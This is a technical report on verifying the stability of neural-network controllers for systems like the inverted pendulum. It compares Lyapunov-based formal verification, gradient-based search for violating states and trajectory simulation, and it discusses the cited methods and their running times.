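# Formal verification, adversarial search and trajectory simulation as checks on the stability of a learned controller

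## Stability of a learned controller and the three ways of checking it

A learned controller is a neural network that takes in the state of a physical system, such as the angle and speed of a robot's joint, and outputs the force or torque to apply next. Engineers want the controller to stabilise the system, which means that from any state in some known set, the system should reach its target and stay there. Training alone does not guarantee this, because it covers only finitely many states and the network can fail at a state in between.

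Researchers check for stability in three ways. Formal verification is a computation that proves a mathematical condition for stability at every state in a region. Adversarial search uses gradients to look for a state that violates the condition. Trajectory simulation runs the system from many starting states and counts how many runs arrive at the target. These checks can produce different results for the same controller. Explaining why requires stating the condition, which goes back to the 1892 thesis of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov.

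### A pendulum with a weak motor

The usual test case is an inverted pendulum: a rigid arm of length l with a mass m at its end and a motor at the pivot, which has to hold the arm upright. If θ is the angle from upright, the arm moves according to

ml²θ'' = mgl sin θ − βθ' + u,

where g is the acceleration of gravity, β the friction and u the motor's torque. The state x is the pair (θ, θ'), angle and speed. Gravity pulls hardest when the arm is horizontal, with torque mgl. A motor much stronger than that makes the problem easy, since the controller can simply cancel gravity. Below mgl, as Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, explains, there are states from which no controller can drive the arm straight to the goal, and it has to pump in energy by swinging first.

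Published experiments cover torque limits both above and below mgl. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains controllers with limits of 8.15 mgl and 1.02 mgl. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) allows a third of mgl for a controller that observes only the angle. With that limit, the motor can hold a motionless arm up to about 19.5 degrees from upright, where sin θ = 1/3. If the arm is released at rest any further out, it falls whatever the network commands and can reach the top only by swinging. The state then has to move away from the target before approaching it, so plain distance to the target is a poor measure of progress.

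Once the controller is in place, u is a function u(x) of the state, so the present state determines what happens next. The system and its controller together are called the closed loop. In continuous time, the closed loop is x' = f(x, u(x)), where x' is the rate of change of the state. In discrete time, it is x⁺ = f(x, u(x)), where x⁺ is the state one time step later. Li and colleagues work in continuous time, and Yang and colleagues work in discrete time. Stability is a property of the closed loop, not of the network, so the same network may no longer hold the arm up if a heavier mass is hung on it.

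An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop does not leave once it is there. The coordinates below place the target at x = 0. The target is an equilibrium only if the network's output there is exactly the input that holds the system still. That input is zero torque for the upright pendulum and a quarter of the weight from each rotor for a hovering four-rotor drone. A trained network will generally miss this value slightly, so both groups enforce it by subtracting the network's raw output at the target from its raw output at every state, then adding the holding input.

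The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to it. In one dimension, it can be determined directly from the equation. Tedrake uses the example x' = −x + x³, which has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. The state moves towards 0 if it starts between −1 and 1, and diverges if it starts below −1 or above 1. The region of attraction of 0 is therefore the open interval from −1 to 1.

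There is no such shortcut for the pendulum with limited torque. *Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems* studies a real pendulum with mgl of about 2.98 newton metres, and two variants with a longer and a shorter arm, with the torque capped at a half, a quarter and an eighth of mgl. The controller is a classical linear one, not a network. It brings the arm upright from any starting state when the torque is uncapped, but only from a limited region of starting states under a cap. The paper approximates the true region with 100,000 simulations per setting, starting from angles of up to half a turn and speeds of up to 10 radians per second.

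### Lyapunov's theorem

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number, much as energy does. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory in a region. The requirement that V fall at every state of the region is the decrease condition. In continuous time it reads

V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)) < 0,

where ∇V is the gradient of V, and in discrete time V(x⁺) < V(x). Both apply at every state except the equilibrium, where nothing moves and V cannot fall. To test either inequality at a given state, one needs no solution of the equation of motion, only the values of V and f. This is what makes the method useful: a claim about the whole future of the system turns into an inequality about single states.

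The theorem uses two kinds of set. A sublevel set consists of all states where V is at most a chosen number c. A forward invariant set is one that no trajectory leaves once it is inside.

Let S be a closed, bounded, forward invariant set that contains the equilibrium. Let V be a continuously differentiable function that is zero at the equilibrium and, at every other state in S, is positive and decreases along trajectories. Then every trajectory that starts in S converges to the equilibrium, so S lies inside the region of attraction.

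The proof uses the fact that V keeps falling along a trajectory in S but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L. If L were positive, the trajectory would stay forever among the states of S with V ≥ L. That set is closed and bounded and does not contain the equilibrium, so V' has a negative maximum, −m, on it. V would then fall by at least m per unit of time and drop below zero after a time V(x(0))/m, which is impossible. So L is zero, and since V is zero only at the equilibrium, the state converges there. The same argument works in discrete time if f and V are continuous, with the change in V per step replacing the derivative.

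In many papers, V must decrease by at least a fixed fraction at each step. Yang and colleagues require V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some constant κ between 0 and 1, so after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value.

The theorem requires the sublevel set to be bounded. Li and colleagues leave this condition out of their statement of the theorem, which does no harm because their actual check runs inside a box. The earlier system x' = −x + x³ shows why the condition is needed. Along its trajectories, the function V = x²/(1 + x⁴) has derivative −2x²(1 − x²)²(1 + x²)/(1 + x⁴)², which is negative everywhere except at the three equilibria. The sublevel set V ≤ 0.2 is forward invariant and contains only one equilibrium, the origin. But besides the interval |x| ≤ 0.46 around the origin, the set includes the unbounded region |x| ≥ 2.19. From x = 3, the state goes to infinity while V keeps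 decreasing.

If V falls throughout a bounded sublevel set, that set is forward invariant, because a trajectory could leave only if V rose through c. In practice, one checks the condition over a box of states B, and the sublevel set may extend beyond B. A trajectory can then leave B while V is still falling and enter states where the condition has not been checked. Yang and colleagues take S to be the part of B where V is below a threshold ρ, and also require that x⁺ lie in B for every x in S. Since x⁺ is in B and V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) < ρ, x⁺ is also in S. This argument gives no guarantee for states of B outside S, even those where V falls. In continuous time, the corresponding requirement of Li and colleagues is that the motion point inwards wherever the sublevel set meets a wall of B.

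The extra requirement allows a larger set to be accepted. Yang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example, x⁺ = x + 0.1u with u = −x, where V is the squared distance to the origin and B is the square with sides from −1 to 1. Each step shrinks the state by a tenth, so the whole square is forward invariant and every state in it converges to the origin. Earlier methods accepted only a sublevel set of V that fits inside the square. The largest such set is the unit disc, which covers 79 per cent of the square's area.

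### Two claims that are easy to confuse

A certificate is a Lyapunov function V together with the set on which its conditions are supposed to hold. A paper that presents one makes two claims. The first concerns only the closed loop, and is that the controller stabilises the system from the states in the set. The second is that this particular V decreases everywhere in the set. By Lyapunov's theorem the second claim implies the first, but a controller can easily stabilise the system from all of these states even if the chosen V does not decrease at some of them.

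Friction gives a familiar case. A pendulum hanging downwards with no motor comes to rest at the bottom, and its mechanical energy looks like the natural V. But Tedrake computes the energy's rate of change as −bθ'², with b the friction, and this is zero whenever the speed is zero. At the turning point of every swing the strict decrease condition fails, for an instant, in a system that plainly settles. (An extension of the theorem due to LaSalle covers this case, by asking whether the system could remain at states where V does not fall.)

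V can also increase along a trajectory of a stable system. For example, every trajectory of the system x₁' = −x₁ + 4x₂, x₂' = −x₂ converges to the origin. Yet with V = x₁² + x₂², the derivative of V at the state (1, 1) is +4, because a trajectory starting there first moves away from the origin. The problem is the choice of V. With V = x₁² + 5x₂², the derivative is −2(x₁ − 2x₂)² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin.

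For a stable linear system like this one, there is always a quadratic V that works. For nonlinear systems, some Lyapunov function exists under mild conditions, but it may lie outside the family being searched. Tedrake mentions stable polynomial systems that have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. A neural V is limited by its architecture and by how long it was trained, so a condition may fail because of V rather than the controller.

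Trajectories can also converge when no V exists. Tedrake describes a swing-up controller for the pendulum that adds energy when the arm has less than it would have standing upright and removes energy when it has more. This brings the arm to the top from almost every starting state, but a small push at the top can send it all the way round before it comes back. The upright position therefore attracts trajectories without being stable in Lyapunov's sense, which requires that a state starting near enough to the equilibrium stay near it. A strict Lyapunov function around the upright position would rule out such excursions, so none can exist. A check that only tests whether trajectories reach the top would not detect this instability.

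### The three checks

Li and colleagues apply all three checks to the same trained pair of networks, u and V. Their condition differs from the textbook one near the target. V's output passes through a sigmoid, whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1, so V is never exactly zero. Its lowest point also need not lie exactly at the target. The gradient of V is zero at that point, so V' is zero there too. If the point is slightly off target, it is therefore a violating state, meaning a state at which the certificate's conditions fail.

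They therefore exclude a small inner set V ≤ c₁ and require V to decrease only in the band between c₁ and an outer threshold c₂, along with the inward motion at the walls of the box. If both requirements hold, the inner and outer sets are forward invariant, and every trajectory from the outer set enters the inner one in finite time. A later tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), requires V' ≤ −κV in the band, which also bounds the time to reach the inner set by ln(c₂/c₁)/κ.

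It is not known whether a trajectory inside the inner set reaches the target. It cannot leave the set, but it might circle or settle slightly to one side of the target. How much this matters depends on the size of the inner set. For the pendulum limited to 1.02 mgl, Li and colleagues report c₁ = 0.0103 and c₂ = 0.98, and the inner set takes up 0.016 per cent of the estimated region of attraction. The figure is below 0.1 per cent for every system they list, which is small enough for most engineering purposes.

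With the condition fixed, the checks are as follows.

- **Formal verification**: a verifier proves the condition throughout the domain. It ranges over all states in the region, uncountably many, which it handles by bounding V and V' over whole boxes of states at once.
- **PGD search**: projected gradient descent, a method that repeatedly steps in the direction of greater violation and moves back into the region if it has left it, looks for a violating state. The controller passes if a strong search finds none. The check ranges over the states that the search visits.
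- **Trajectory check**: a simulator runs the closed loop from random starting states in the outer set V ≤ c₂ and records whether each run converges. It ranges over the sampled starting states, each followed for a finite time.

Li and colleagues order the three checks by strength, with formal verification the strongest and the hardest to apply to systems with many state variables. The checks also differ in what they test, which this order doesn't show. Verification and PGD search both test the inequality that V has to satisfy, while the trajectory check tests the controller directly and uses V only to choose where the runs start.

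They also call all three "verification", adding "empirical" or "Monte-Carlo" where it applies. This report uses the word only for proofs, because the looser usage misleads. For example, Demirhan Coskun and colleagues describe their regions as certified and their method as preserving formal guarantees. Their procedure starts with a large threshold for V, draws random states, and lowers the threshold whenever it finds a state at which V does not fall. This is a reasonable search but not a proof, because any finite number of draws may miss violating states and leave the threshold too high.

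### What one verdict implies about another

If all three checks use the same equations of motion and the same region, and every computation is exact, some implications always hold.

If formal verification proves that the controller is stable, adversarial search cannot find a violating state, because none exists. Every trajectory that starts in the outer set also converges, at least into any inner set the proof excluded, though a simulation that stops too early may not show this.

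A violating state rules out a proof for that V on that set, but it does not imply that any trajectory diverges, as the state (1, 1) in the linear example shows. One can often keep most of the certificate by lowering c₂ until the set excludes the violating state, or by retraining V without changing the controller.

A trajectory that starts inside the claimed set and truly fails to reach the target, or the inner set, is a more serious problem. By the theorem, the conditions must then fail somewhere in the set. If the trajectory leaves the set, they fail at the point of exit. If it stays inside without converging, V does not decrease at some state, either on the trajectory or among the states it keeps returning to ever more closely. Changing V alone cannot fix this. Either the controller must change or the set must shrink to exclude the starting state.

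The other results are inconclusive. A search that finds no counterexample does not rule one out among the states it did not visit, and a thousand simulated runs that converge do not prove that a run from another starting state will. Tedrake notes that sampled values of V and V' could support a claim about the states in between if one assumes enough smoothness, but the claim then depends on that assumption. A verifier's failure to find a proof is not a refutation either. The tutorial's verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and "unknown" may mean only that the time ran out.

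## How formal verification proves the decrease condition

Neural network verifiers work on boxes, sets in which each state variable ranges over an interval. The decrease condition has to hold only where V is below some threshold, and the shape of that set depends on the network V. The condition therefore has to be rewritten as a statement about every state of a box.

### The two statements to prove

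In discrete time, Yang and colleagues do this with an "or". Given a box B, a threshold ρ and a rate κ, the verifier has to prove that every x in B satisfies

(V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ ∈ B) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

Under this statement, whenever a state x in the box B has V(x) < ρ, V must decrease at the next step and the next state must stay in B. States with V(x) ≥ ρ are exempt. If the statement holds, every trajectory that starts in the part of B where V < ρ converges to the target.

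Earlier methods required V to fall on the whole box. Yang and colleagues found that this requirement made a proof impossible for a drone moving in a vertical plane, because gradient search kept finding states that violated it throughout training. To find the largest ρ that works, they start from an estimate, scale it until they have one value that verifies and one that fails, and then repeatedly halve the gap between them, though each value they try requires a complete verification run.

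The continuous-time version of Li and colleagues has two thresholds, c₁ < c₂, and two parts:

V'(x) < 0 or V(x) < c₁ or V(x) > c₂, for every x in B;

f(x, u(x)) · n(x) < 0 or V(x) > c₂, for every x on the boundary of B.

Here n(x) is the outward normal, which points straight out of the box. On the wall where the variable xᵢ has its largest value, the second part reduces to xᵢ' < 0 wherever V ≤ c₂.

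Together, the two parts keep every trajectory inside the outer set V ≤ c₂. As in the proof of Lyapunov's theorem, V' has a negative maximum, −m, on the band c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, so V falls to c₁ within time (c₂ − c₁)/m.

That last step needs the band to include its inner edge, V = c₁. The theorem in the 2025 paper omits the edge, so the finite-time claim can fail. For example, if x' = x − x³, V = x² and c₁ = 1, V falls wherever it is above 1, but a trajectory from x = 2 approaches x = 1 and never reaches it. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues includes the edge and requires V' ≤ −κV, which removes the problem.

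### Proving an inequality on an interval

A box contains infinitely many states, so a proof has to cover many at once. The simplest tool is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each intermediate quantity from the ranges of its inputs.

For the one-dimensional system x' = x + u with the controller u = −2x and V = x², the derivative of V is V' = 2x(x + u). If x lies in [1, 2], then u lies in [−4, −2], x + u in [−3, 0] and 2x in [2, 4], so V' lies in [−12, 0]. The upper bound of 0 does not prove the decrease condition, because V' has to be strictly negative.

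We now split the interval at 1.5. On [1, 1.5], x + u is at most 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and 2x is at least 2, so V' ≤ −1. On [1.5, 2], x + u is at most 2 − 3 = −1 and 2x is at least 3, so V' ≤ −3. Both bounds are negative, so the condition holds on all of [1, 2].

The same calculation on an interval [a, b] with a > 0 gives b − 2a as the upper bound on x + u. The proof succeeds only if this bound is negative, so b must be below 2a. Ten such intervals can cover everything from 0.001 to 1. But an interval that starts at 0 would need b < 0, so it fails however short it is. Splitting [0, b] in half always leaves [0, b/2], which fails for the same reason.

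Interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent. Its upper bound of 0 on [1, 2] combines x = 2 with u = −2, although the controller outputs −2 only at x = 1. The true V' is −2x², which is at most −2 on that interval, and a better bounding method can prove this. At the equilibrium, however, V' is 0, so no method can give a correct negative upper bound on an interval containing 0.

### SMT solvers

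A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that make a logical formula true, here a formula about real numbers. To verify the decrease condition, one gives the solver the negation of that condition, which states that some x in B has V(x) between c₁ and c₂ and V'(x) ≥ 0. If the solver proves that no such x exists, the decrease condition holds.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, note that the solver Z3 is exact but limited to polynomials. It therefore cannot handle the sine in the pendulum equation or the tanh in many networks. For such functions they use dReal, which divides the box of possible variable values into pieces and uses interval arithmetic to discard those where the formula cannot be true.

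dReal has a tolerance, δ, which the user sets. The answer "unsat" means that no state satisfies the formula, and it is a proof. The answer "δ-sat" means only that the formula might have a solution if one loosened its inequalities by δ. In the example above, with δ = 0.001, the violation V' ≥ 0 becomes V' ≥ −0.001, and every state with |x| below about 0.022 satisfies that. V falls at all of these states except the equilibrium itself, so nearly all of them would be false alarms. The tolerance can thus make dReal reject a good certificate but not accept a bad one.

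Formal verification limits the size of the networks. Liu and colleagues chose their network sizes to suit dReal, and found that two hidden layers of up to 30 neurons, or three of up to 10, were a good compromise between expressiveness and verifiability.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. It suits networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. If z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, the output y satisfies

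y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uβ, y ≤ z − l(1 − β),

where the variable β is either 0 or 1. With β = 1 the constraints force y = z, and with β = 0 they force y = 0. The encoding is exact, but a network with N such units has up to 2ᴺ on-off patterns, and the solver has to rule out most of them without trying each one.

In *Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic*, Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues use this encoding to compute the largest value of V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x) over the region. If the maximum is at most 0, the condition holds. Otherwise, the solver returns the state with the worst violation. The expression is exactly 0 at the target, so the maximum in a successful proof is always exactly 0, which leaves no margin for rounding error. A solver that computes with rounded numbers can therefore confirm the condition only up to its numerical tolerance.

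The equations of motion have to be piecewise linear too, and most are not. Abdelgawad and colleagues replace the pendulum's equation with a small ReLU network that has two layers of five neurons. Their proof applies to this approximation, and it extends to the original equation only if the analysis also accounts for the fitting error. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Clark and colleagues instead divide the region into a grid and bound the original equation above and below by linear functions in each cell, refining the grid where the bounds are too loose. A proof that uses these bounds holds for the original equation.

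Exact solving is slow, especially when training calls the solver at every iteration. Abdelgawad and colleagues cut the training time for their five-neuron pendulum controllers from about 34 minutes to under 2 by first training on simulated trajectories, which left fewer violations to repair using the solver.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Both Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN. For each box, it computes a bound that is correct but may be loose, rather than solving the problem exactly. If the bound is too loose to show whether the decrease condition holds, the verifier splits the box.

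The verifier aims to prove that F > 0 on a box, where F is −V' for the decrease condition in continuous time. To bound F, it represents F as a computation graph, a sequence of simple operations such as additions, multiplications and activations. The graph includes the dynamics, the controller and V. In continuous time, it must also include the gradient of V, so the verifier adds the operations of the chain rule.

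**Linear relaxation.** The verifier encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions. For a ReLU unit whose input z is between l and u there are three cases. If l ≥ 0, the output equals z, and if u ≤ 0, it equals 0, so no error arises. If l < 0 < u, the verifier uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph of the function. To get l and u in the first place, the verifier runs the same bounding procedure on the earlier part of the network.

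For a product pq, where p lies in [p₁, p₂] and q in [q₁, q₂], the starting point is that (p − p₁)(q − q₁) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

pq ≥ q₁p + p₁q − p₁q₁,

which is linear in p and q. The other three pairs of end points give one more lower bound and two upper bounds, known as the McCormick envelopes. Even with the better of the two lower bounds at each point, the error can reach a quarter of (p₂ − p₁)(q₂ − q₁). Products are the main difficulty in continuous time, because V' is a sum of products, one for each state variable. Li and colleagues name this as the reason their verifier struggles with larger systems. They also had to derive new relaxations for the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid, since building these from products and squares gave bounds that were too loose.

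**Backward propagation.** The verifier then works from the output back to the input, replacing each operation by one of its linear bounds. A small example is F(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 1/4 on [−1, 1]. The true minimum is 1/4, at x = 0. Interval arithmetic gives 0 − 1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4 as a lower bound, and so fails. Replacing ReLU(x) by its lower line αx gives instead

F(x) ≥ (α − 1/2)x + 1/4.

With α = 1/2, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1/4, which proves the claim. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is −1/4 again. The bound therefore depends on α, which the verifier can improve by gradient steps. The α in the verifier's name refers to this parameter, and the β refers to additional variables that the verifier optimises when it splits on the input of a neuron instead of the state.

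In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the replacement layer by layer, using the lower line where a unit's output has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear lower bound, F(x) ≥ a · x + b, that holds on the whole box. The bound's smallest value is at a corner of the box and takes one line of arithmetic to compute. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the entire pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

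On the earlier example, this method needs no splitting. It simplifies x + u to exactly −x, and one of the McCormick bounds on 2x · (−x) over [1, 2] gives V' ≤ 2 − 4x, which is at most −2. On any interval [a, b] with a > 0, it gives V' ≤ −2a², so b no longer has to be below 2a, but with a = 0 the bound is still 0.

If the bound does not determine whether the condition holds throughout a box, the verifier cuts the box in two and bounds each half. It can halve the longest edge, or the edge with the largest |aᵢ| times width, since the linear bound varies most in that direction. Smaller boxes have tighter relaxations, and more of the ReLU units stay on or stay off throughout each box. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

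Because the verified statement is an "or", the verifier can discard a box as soon as one of the alternatives holds throughout it. A box that lies entirely outside the sublevel set therefore needs no bound on V'. If a box straddles the threshold, the verifier must either show that V decreases on the whole box, including the part outside the set, or split the box again.

A run normally starts with a PGD search of the whole region. If this finds a violating state, the verdict is "falsified" and the run stops. Otherwise, the verifier computes bounds once without splitting, then splits the region into smaller boxes and searches them for violating states as it goes. The verdict is "verified" when no unsettled box remains. If time runs out first, the verdict is "unknown".

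Li and colleagues modified the verifier to continue when its search inside a box finds a violating state. It raises c₁ or lowers c₂, whichever is nearer, until the state is outside the band. Boxes it has already proved remain proved because the condition now covers fewer states. One run therefore finds usable thresholds, whereas bisection would need many runs. If c₁ and c₂ meet, no certificate remains and the verdict is "falsified".

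*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the splitting into boxes but bounds the condition on each box with a Taylor expansion, using limits on the networks' first and second derivatives. *Hyperlyve* (2026) is an exact method for continuous-time systems in which V is a ReLU network. Such a V is linear on each of a finite number of regions and has no gradient on the borders between them. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, it is enough to check V' < 0 in the interior of every region.

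### What to do about the equilibrium

None of these methods can prove V' < 0 on a box containing the target, because V' is 0 at the target. Near the target, V' is so close to 0 that rounding errors and tolerances can hide its sign. Researchers deal with this in four ways, which leave different amounts unproved.

The crudest approach is to leave out a small ball around the target. Wu and colleagues require V to fall by at least a fixed amount η per step everywhere outside a ball of radius ε. They prove that every trajectory from the claimed region then enters the ball in finite time and returns to it infinitely often. It may leave between visits, because V can rise inside the ball and the ball is not a sublevel set of V. They also show that, for any chosen larger ball, a small enough ε guarantees convergence to that ball. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov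 Functions* (2026) also excludes a ball, to avoid underflow, where numbers become too small for the computer to represent.

Leaving a sublevel set V ≤ c₁ out of the check, as Li and colleagues do, takes no more computation and gives a better guarantee, since a trajectory that enters such a set cannot leave it.

A numerical tolerance in the verified inequality has a similar effect but is easier to overlook. In a code example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the verifier accepts V(x⁺) − 0.9V(x) < 10⁻⁶. If a trajectory stays where this holds, V shrinks by at least a tenth at each step, to within 10⁻⁶, and eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵ or lower. Below that level, the inequality allows V to rise.

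A third approach closes the gap by proving stability near the target separately. Liu and colleagues write the closed loop as x' = Ax + g(x), where the matrix A describes its linear behaviour at the target and g is the remainder, which shrinks faster than x. If the linear part is stable, then for any positive definite matrix Q (one for which xᵀQx > 0 at every x other than 0) there is a matrix P with PA + AᵀP = −Q. The function xᵀPx then has the derivative

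−xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).

The first term is negative, and it outweighs the second when x is close enough to the target. The remaining step is to find a c such that 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r|x|² whenever xᵀPx ≤ c, where r is slightly below the smallest eigenvalue of Q.

Given this inequality, dReal may still return a false counterexample near the target, since both sides vanish there. Liu and colleagues therefore use the mean value theorem to replace it by a stronger one,

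2‖P · Dg(x)‖ ≤ r,

where Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g. At the target, the left side is 0 and the right side is r, which is positive. The inequality now has room to spare exactly where the old one had none, and dReal can prove it on a region that includes the target. For a pendulum with a linear controller and no torque limit, the left side never exceeds about 0.98, while r is 0.9999. dReal proved the inequality for all states within a millisecond, which shows that this closed loop is stable from every starting state.

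Farther from the target, Liu and colleagues use a neural Lyapunov function W. They verify that W decreases along trajectories in the band c₁ ≤ W ≤ c₂, and that every state with W ≤ c₁ lies in the region xᵀPx ≤ c. If the set W ≤ c₂ does not touch the edge of the domain, every trajectory that starts in it enters the inner region and converges to the target, so no part of the set is left unproved. Unlike the other approaches, this one requires the closed loop to have continuous derivatives and a stable linear part at the target, which rules out a ReLU controller with a kink there.

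More recent papers follow the same plan but use different arguments near the target. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) builds a quadratic part into V so that V provably decreases there. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) takes inequalities whose two sides reach zero together and replaces them with a condition on second derivatives. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses a separate bound for the inner neighbourhood, so the solver only has to check the outer shell and the boundary of the box. The paper verifies its examples with both dReal and α,β-CROWN.

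Proving contraction also avoids the problem. Contraction means that neighbouring trajectories approach each other at some minimum rate. That rate does not drop to zero at the equilibrium, so the condition keeps its margin there. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses bound propagation to train controllers with guarantees of this kind.

The fourth approach is to build V so that some of the conditions hold by design. Yang and colleagues use

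V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where φ is a neural network, x* the target, I the identity matrix, R a trained matrix, ε a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ the sum of absolute values. Whatever values training gives to φ and R, V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The verifier then only has to prove that V falls and that the next state stays in the box. Abdelgawad and colleagues get the same property from a network that can only increase along fixed directions away from the target.

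This kind of V can also help with the decrease condition, because in discrete time the inequality is V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), which allows equality at the target. Suppose that V = |x|, x⁺ = 0.9x and κ = 0.05, so that the claim is 0.95|x| − 0.9|x| ≥ 0. On [0, 1], |x| is x and the left side is 0.05x, so linear bounds prove the claim, including at the target. Linear bounds fail on an interval with 0 in its interior, because both absolute values bend at 0 and the verifier has to bound the first term from below and the second from above. The verifier must therefore cut exactly at the target. Repeatedly halving [−1, 2] never does this, because the cuts fall at 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the target.

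This probably does not remove the problem for real systems, where the dynamics are nonlinear and the arithmetic has rounding errors. Li and colleagues say the earlier method of Yang and colleagues leaves out a small rectangle around the target. The construction is also harder to use in continuous time, because V then needs a gradient and an absolute value has no gradient at zero.

### How long the proofs take

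Li and colleagues timed dReal and α,β-CROWN on the continuous-time condition, with the following results.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.94 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.00 s |
| Pendulum, torque up to 8.15 mgl | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.64 s |
| Pendulum, torque up to 1.02 mgl | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.94 s |
| Path tracking, larger steering limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.77 s |
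| Path tracking, smaller steering limit | 2 | 142 s | 3.67 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s |

The Van der Pol oscillator is a standard nonlinear test system, the double integrator is a mass pushed along a line, and the cartpole is a pole balanced on a moving cart. In two dimensions, α,β-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times faster than dReal. (The paper's stated range is 40 to 10,000, but its figures for path tracking with the larger limit give a ratio of 30.) Some of the speedup comes from hardware, because α,β-CROWN runs on a graphics processor and dReal benefits little from one. The figures are also single examples, and dReal's times depend heavily on the networks. Liu and colleagues needed only 973 seconds with dReal on a laptop to verify a neural Lyapunov function for a Van der Pol system, though that system had no controller to train.

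Going from two state variables to four raised α,β-CROWN's running time from about 4 seconds to 21 hours. Much of the increase comes from splitting the region into boxes. A proof that needs 100 pieces along each axis needs 10,000 boxes in two dimensions and 100 million in four. The time spent on the proof itself may grow even faster than the total running time, because fixed start-up time can make up most of a run that lasts only a few seconds. With six state variables, Li and colleagues could not prove the decrease condition over the whole band.

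Verification looks much faster in discrete time, but the regions also differ greatly in size, so the times are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues verified a cartpole controller in 129 seconds, while the mixed-integer verifier of Wu and colleagues, whose method had produced the controller, took 448. The discrete-time condition has fewer products to bound because it contains no gradient of V. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the method of Wu and colleagues gave cartpole regions with an average volume of 0.021, compared with 306 for Li and colleagues' own method.

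### Reachability analysis

Another kind of proof, reachability analysis, does not use V. It starts from a set of initial states and computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can reach after one time step. It then repeats this from the new set. The result bounds all trajectories from the initial set, but only over a finite time. For example, it can prove that a drone avoids an obstacle for ten seconds, or that it is near its target after ten seconds. It does not prove anything about later behavior unless the final set lies inside an already verified region of attraction.

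The enclosures also tend to grow. Take the system x' = x + u with u = −2x again, now in time steps of 0.1, so that x⁺ = x + 0.1(x + u) = 0.9x. The true set of reachable states shrinks by a tenth at each step. Interval arithmetic that treats x and u as independent evaluates 1.1x + 0.1u with x in [−1, 1] and u in [−2, 2], which gives [−1.3, 1.3]. After ten steps the computed interval is almost 14 times its original width, while the true one is about a third of its original width. Better methods track the dependence between x and u, but some error remains and carries over from step to step.

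Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, encountered this problem with a small drone modelled on a gliding seed. The system has six state variables, and a small neural network adjusts the drone's centre of mass every half second. They wanted to prove that the drone eventually stays close to a given path permanently, but the reachability tool CORA does not support an unlimited time span. They also had to simplify the complex equations of motion before CORA would run. Even then, for any reasonably large set of starting states, the computed set grew exponentially after a few time steps. As verifiers do for the decrease condition, they divided the starting set into smaller pieces, then computed the reachable set for each and combined the results.

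## How gradient search looks for violating states

A search for a violating state, unlike a proof, evaluates the decrease condition only at individual states. Each evaluation takes one pass through the networks and the equations of motion, so it needs little more computation with twelve state variables than with two. Researchers use such searches when a system is too large for a proof, when they need states to train on, and as a quick first stage before a verifier computes bounds.

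### The algorithm

PGD search needs a function that is positive only at violating states. For the decrease condition in continuous time, Li and colleagues use

L(x) = min(V'(x), V(x) − c₁, c₂ − V(x)).

This is positive only if V is rising at x and x lies between the two thresholds. The search tries to make L as large as possible:

1. Draw a batch of random starting states from the box.
2. Compute the gradient of L at each state, keeping the weights of the networks fixed.
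3. Move each state a small step along its gradient, from x to x + α∇L(x), where α is the step size.
4. If a coordinate has left the box, set it to the nearest value inside. This is the projection in the method's name.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then restart from new random states.

A verifier can stop at the first violating state it finds, but a search used in training collects many. Li and colleagues keep a list of the worst violating states, adjust the networks to remove the violations, and stop when the search has found no new ones for a set number of rounds. This stage of training took about four minutes for the pendulum with torque limited to 1.02 mgl and more than three hours for a drone with six state variables.

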